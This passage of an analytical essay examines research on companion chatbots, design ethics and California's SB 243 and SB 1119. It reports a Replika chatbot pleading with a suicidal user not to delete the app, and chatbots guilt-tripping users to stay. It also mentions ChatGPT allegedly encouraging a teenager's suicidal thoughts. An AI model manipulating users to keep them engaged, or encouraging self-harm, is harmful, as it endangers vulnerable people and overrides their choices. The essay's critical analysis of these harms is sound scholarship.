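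| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 (155 finished) | 21 days | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day | No significant difference | No significant difference in social health or relationships |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 (500 finished) | 14 days | No AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day | Fell further in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations | In-person contact rose in the two-week group |

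The trial by Fang and colleagues is the largest, but everyone in it used ChatGPT, so the small overall changes could have come from the holidays or the season, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants who chose to spend longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned them to heavy use, and people having a bad month may have talked to it more.

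The trial did randomly assign topics, and people given personal ones, meant to resemble conversations with a companion, finished slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. But they were also less dependent on the chatbot, which is a little surprising if intimate conversation makes people dependent. Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

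Guingrich and Graziano ran the trial closest to what Shevlin had in mind. They found no sign that Replika harmed people's social lives or relieved their loneliness. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. Their scores on a separate measure of social health were no better, so their answers may have reflected enthusiasm for the chatbot as much as its effects.

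The trial also weakens the idea that companions are addictive for people in general. Four weeks after it ended, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. However, these people used Replika because researchers paid them to. Someone who downloads it after a divorce may be much more likely to get attached. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a small effect on loneliness, such as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

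That newer trial has the strongest evidence that AI can displace human company, but it studied AI assistants rather than companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, participants who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people and became less lonely than those who gave them up for a day. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

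Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. Shevlin worried that chatbots are a poor substitute for friends because they can't give much practical help, but here they may have reduced people's contact with friends by giving that kind of help.

The result calls for some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect to benefit from a break may report that they did. Those in the two-week group also earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with less than $6 in the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%, against 14%), which could have skewed the comparison, although the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this.

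None of the three trials tested whether people became worse at socialising. Fang and colleagues measured how much people socialised, and Zhao and colleagues also measured how satisfying they found it, but someone can see fewer friends without becoming less socially skilled. Guingrich and Graziano came closest by asking participants to rate their own social competence at the start and end, but they didn't report a comparison of the two groups. A better test would have strangers talk to participants before and after several months of chatbot use and rate their social skills without knowing who had used one. It would also need to include teenagers, since a few weeks is little time for an adult to lose a skill acquired over decades.

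### Rare but severe harm

Trials like these mostly measure average effects, and a product that is harmless on average can still be disastrous for a few people. Suppose a companion chatbot severely harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 981 participants would have less than a one in ten chance of including such a person, but an app with a million users would harm about a hundred. The null result from Guingrich and Graziano is therefore compatible with the worst interpretation of the Belgian case. They did look separately at 31 Replika users with signs of psychological vulnerability and found no greater social impact than in the others, but 31 people are far too few to rule out a rare harm.

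Individual tragedies can alert people to a danger, but they don't show how common it is. There may also be rare benefits that are just as important. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit companion chatbots with easing their suicidal thoughts. Shevlin thinks researchers need more detailed data to predict which users a companion will help and which it will harm. A few minutes a day with a companion seems likely to have little effect on most adults, but the effect on heavy users and people in crisis is largely unknown.

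### Can a relationship with a chatbot be valuable in itself?

Many people think love is valuable apart from any good it does, and in the handbook chapter Shevlin asks whether a relationship with an AI could have that kind of value. He considers three objections. Many philosophers think love must be reciprocal, with each person sharing the other's interests, but present chatbots plausibly have no interests to share. Love also seems to involve agency, and Replika can't really choose whether to accept a user's advances, because the company decides what it will do. Finally, on many theories love involves feeling, which today's systems probably lack. If so, Shevlin suggests, people who love chatbots might be making a "catastrophic moral mistake" by giving their affection to something no more sentient than a pocket calculator. The objection about agency might apply even to a conscious chatbot,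 if its makers had left it no choice but to love its user. Friendship may be easier to achieve, partly because people usually have several friends, who can play different roles in their lives. The philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot could in principle meet even Aristotle's demanding standard for friendship, which he takes to require mutuality, authenticity, equality and a variety of shared activities. Shevlin doubts that any existing system meets that standard, but he thinks it is worth working out which kinds of friendship an AI could offer.

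## How does Shevlin propose to reduce the harms, and is better design enough?

Shevlin ends the 2024 paper by discussing how developers could make companion chatbots less harmful, beginning with three obstacles. One is that language models generate text partly at random, in response to whatever users type, so developers can't fully control what a chatbot will do. Claire Boine, who tried Replika for a 2023 paper on European law, reported that it tried to talk her out of deleting the app, even after she told it she was suffering and threatened to end her life if it didn't let her go. Some users also deliberately bypass a model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking.

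Developers also don't know enough about which conversations help or harm which users, and Shevlin found very little long-term data. The trials published since then mostly measure average effects, so they are little help to a company deciding what to do about a user who has started talking to its chatbot for five hours a day.

The third obstacle is that people sometimes want conversations that are bad for them. They may seek encouragement to harm themselves or a sympathetic listener for radical political views. Shevlin offers no rule for such cases and thinks the right response will depend heavily on context. Research and better engineering can't remove this obstacle, because a developer who knew exactly what a conversation would do to a user would still have to decide whether to allow it.

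### Principles, machine ethics and psychological needs

Shevlin suggests developers draw on three bodies of work. The first is a set of five principles that the AI4People project proposed in 2018. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice (fairness) and autonomy (respecting people's choices). The fifth, explicability, requires that people can understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it. Shevlin thinks strictly following these principles could prevent most of the harms in his survey. Nonmaleficence, for example, would require a company to build firm safeguards against a chatbot encouraging suicide.

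Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave ethically. In a top-down system, designers program in rules from an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or Kant's. These rules give clear guidance but are hard to apply to messy situations. A bottom-up system learns from experience, somewhat as a child does, which makes it more sensitive to context but less predictable. Hybrid systems combine the two.

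Shevlin classes OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as "primitive hybrid" systems. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be helpful, honest and harmless, so it had people rate the model's answers and used the ratings to adjust it. Anthropic wrote a set of principles, trained a model to judge which answers complied with them, and used those answers for further training. In both cases the developers supply general norms and the model learns from examples how to apply them.

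Shevlin notes that GPT-4's behaviour improved significantly between its early and launch versions, and he has the fairly modest hope that similar methods could prevent "egregious ethical failings" in Social AI. This kind of training is better suited to stopping a chatbot from endorsing suicide than to preventing gradual dependency, because someone rating a single affectionate reply can't tell that the user has received hundreds like it that week.

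The third source is self-determination theory, by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. It holds that people need autonomy (acting voluntarily and in line with their values), competence (feeling skilled) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The METUX model applies the theory to technology at six levels. Shevlin sets a goal for each need at each level, 18 in all. The table below gives one goal for each level.

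| Level | What it covers | One of Shevlin's goals | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Why people start using the technology | Keep peer pressure from pushing people into it | Autonomy |
| Interface | How they operate the software | Let users control and customise conversations | Autonomy |
| Task | The particular activities it supports | Design social tasks that build social skills | Competence |
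| Behaviour | The wider pursuit those activities serve | Help users balance time with AI and with people | Relatedness |
| Life | Effects on a person's life as a whole | Help users avoid emotional dependence | Autonomy |
| Society | Effects on everyone, including non-users | Protect connectedness in human communities | Relatedness |

For example, rehearsing an awkward conversation with a chatbot would be a task, and getting on better with one's family would be the behaviour it supports. The levels are useful because an app can do well at one and badly at another. A pleasant, responsive interface may lead someone to neglect the rest of their life. Shevlin presents the table as a simple proof of concept, and a few entries seem misplaced. For instance, he lists helping people make an informed choice about adopting Social AI under relatedness, though it seems closer to autonomy.

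### A companion that pleads with its user

Boine's conversation with Replika is a good test of all three approaches, although Shevlin doesn't use it that way. Nonmaleficence rules out the chatbot's plea, since pleading with someone who has threatened suicide could easily make things worse. Autonomy also counts against it, because she had decided to leave. Explicability would entitle her to know whether the company had written the plea or the model had learned it in training. But beneficence might favour keeping her in the conversation long enough to offer a crisis line, though this would delay a user who wants to leave. The five principles are not ranked, so the developer has to decide whether beneficence or autonomy matters more.

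A top-down designer could forbid the chatbot from ever discouraging a user from leaving. That would stop the pleading, but it might also stop the chatbot from offering a crisis line, and someone would have to decide whether "I'll miss you" breaks the rule. A bottom-up designer could train the chatbot on thousands of farewells that people had rated. The chatbot might learn to distinguish a tired user from a desperate one, but it would also learn the raters' tastes, and some people like a companion that acts sorry to see them go. A hybrid that firmly bans guilt-tripping and threats and uses trained judgement for everything else seems best. But machine ethics is mainly about how to build a norm into a machine, and the developer still has to choose the norm.

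A designer applying self-determination theory could do more before the user says goodbye. The app could let people delete their accounts without having to discuss it with the character, and it could help them set limits earlier, so that leaving is less painful. But suppose a user has deliberately chosen a clingy, jealous chatbot girlfriend. Shevlin's goal of letting users customise their conversations supports allowing this, while his goal of avoiding emotional dependence counts against it. His table lists both goals under autonomy, so even a designer who always put autonomy first would have to choose between them.

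Companies don't need to resolve these hard cases before they stop chatbots from pleading with users to stay in ordinary conversations, because most goodbyes are easy to handle. When someone simply says they are going to bed, all three approaches favour letting them go, and the wellness app Flourish did so every time in the goodbye study by De Freitas and colleagues.

### Where design falls short

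Shevlin's table lists goals but no ways to measure them. A company that wants to prevent emotional dependence has to define it and decide how much is too much. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in most of the conversations they studied but evidence of harm in only about a tenth, so a company could look reckless or responsible depending on which figure it used. Some goals are easier to measure. For example, a company could have testers say goodbye to its chatbot a few hundred times and publish how often the chatbot tried to stop them from leaving.

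However, a developer may not want to reduce dependency if it earns more when people stay longer. The goodbye study suggests that customers may not punish a developer for keeping them talking, provided it does so subtly. Shevlin's proposals would help developers who already want to reduce dependency, but they give others little reason to start.

Designers can also remove only so much human-likeness. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that people attribute human qualities to chatbots unprompted, and that a chatbot without any such qualities would hardly be a companion. They suggest that the benefits and harms presumably both grow with human-likeness. If so, making a chatbot less human-like to protect some users will make it less useful to others.

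Company design standards also don't bind a hobbyist who runs an open model at home. Strict rules for mainstream apps could push people towards less careful ones, as Shevlin thinks happened when Replika suspended erotic roleplay.

Shevlin answers much of this by calling design "just one part" of reducing harm. He also considers government regulation, industry standards and healthy social norms essential, and accepts that legislators may sometimes need to take drastic action. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he expects developers to solve everything, but the paper doesn't specify which problems the law should handle. The commercial incentive to keep people talking seems the clearest candidate, since a company that voluntarily stops acting on it may lose money to one that doesn't.

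### What the law has added

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Shevlin works, took up the policy questions in the same year. Tomasz Hollanek and Aisha Sobey organised a one-day workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 27 August 2024, which drew more than fifty researchers, technologists and healthcare professionals. They planned for participants to imagine bad futures for Social AI in areas such as elder care and grief, then better ones, and work backwards to policies that might lead to the better ones. The centre's announcement, *Social AI*, doesn't mention Shevlin, so the workshop's recommendations shouldn't be credited to him. The workshop's report, *AI Companions for Health and Mental Wellbeing*, describes Social AI as promising where people have limited access to mental health care, but warns that manipulation and dependency could worsen the problems these products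 are supposed to solve.

California has since passed two laws on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the first, SB 243, in October 2025. New York already had such a law, but SB 243 was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

Shevlin defines Social AI by its primary purpose, whereas the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) goes by what a system can do. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship. Bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help are exempt, but ChatGPT probably isn't, because people use it for almost anything. The law therefore covers much of what Shevlin calls Indirect Social AI. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services'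 *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports this approach, concluding that treating "AI companions" as a separate class of chatbot isn't meaningful for policy purposes.

Under SB 243, operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027 they must report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

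An earlier draft dealt more directly with the commercial incentive. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. A coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill, and the final law has no such rule. Legislators also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support because of this and other amendments, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

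Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The legislature named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that Raine died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

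The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has rules for under-18s that resemble several of Shevlin's goals. From July 2027, the default settings will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

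- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them
- simulating romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support

This would cover a companion that pleads with a child to stay. The word "reasonable" also makes some allowance for Shevlin's first obstacle, since no operator can guarantee what a language model will write. Keeping children talking could become expensive, because public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

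The conflict between a user's wishes and well-being also comes up in the law. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill than SB 1119, on the grounds that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state stops them using it. SB 1119 lets them use companions but gives parents control over how much. Lecher reports that operators must alert parents when a child seems to be in imminent danger of self-harm, but the bill's text lets operators give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead. That option matters to a teenager who would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot if they expected it to tell their parents.

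Small developers remain a partial exception. The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, which would include a hobbyist with a public website. But when someone runs a model on their own computer, there is no outside operator to regulate. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, presumably including most companion start-ups, are also exempt from the law's independent audits until 2032.

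### Do reminders help?

Shevlin suggested that developers could regularly remind users that a companion isn't human and has no mind. California requires something similar, but mostly for children.

| | Who receives it | How often | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlin's suggestion | All users | At regular intervals | The system is not human and lacks consciousness or a mind |
| SB 243, general rule | Users of any chatbot that a reasonable person would mistake for a human | No interval set | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
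| SB 243, known minors | Users the operator knows are under 18 | At least every three hours | The chatbot is artificial and not human, and it is time for a break |
| SB 1119 | Users under 18 | Periodically during long conversations | The child is talking to an AI system |

SB 243 originally required reminders every three hours for all users, but legislators limited them to known minors. Replika's adult users know they have downloaded an AI companion, so the general rule may never apply to them. SB 1119 deletes the older rules for known minors, and its own reminders don't start until July 2027. California laws usually take effect on 1 January after they are signed, so there could be six months in 2027 when neither set of reminders is required.

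The messages differ as well. Someone who believes that their companion is a conscious AI can agree with the statement "this is not a human." Shevlin's version would contradict that belief, but it would also require companies to state as fact a claim that he thinks is weakly supported. SB 1119 avoids this problem for children by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion. A company can comply without taking a position on machine consciousness.

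It is unclear whether reminders do much good. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), a Cambridge policy blog post, argues that disclosure may achieve little because people can know they are talking to code and still have the same experience. The post doesn't test this claim, but it fits the Replika users who say that their companion is an AI and love it regardless. Reminders might still help people who are losing track of the pretence, and a prompt to take a break could be useful whatever someone believes.

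Reminders could also backfire. People in Tomaino's studies argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, so a reminder might make a user less likely to question a companion's advice. A message that nobody is really there could also be painful for someone who has turned to a chatbot in a crisis. A company could test for these effects fairly cheaply by giving reminders to a random half of its users and comparing how dependent, lonely and easily persuaded the two groups became.

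### Europe and the courts

The European Union regulates companion chatbots mainly as one kind of AI among many. Its AI Act restricts emotion recognition, but the Bennett School post points out that those rules cover only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, not from typed conversation. Some of the Act's prohibitions apply to workplaces and schools, which are not where most people talk to a companion. Teo and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to harms that build up within a relationship, often without anyone intending them.

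They also think that laws rely too much on fixed categories of vulnerable people, when a user may become vulnerable through the relationship itself. California's SB 1119 has this problem too. It protects a contented 17-year-old from flattery and emotional reliance, but not a 40-year-old who has come to depend on a companion since a divorce. The Virginia report found documented emotional and relational harms among adults as well as minors. Adults have a stronger claim to make their own mistakes, which is a reason to treat them differently, but that reason is weaker when a company has designed its product to encourage those mistakes.

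Families are suing OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family for help. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Shevlin's definition of Social AI would leave out ChatGPT because it is a general assistant.
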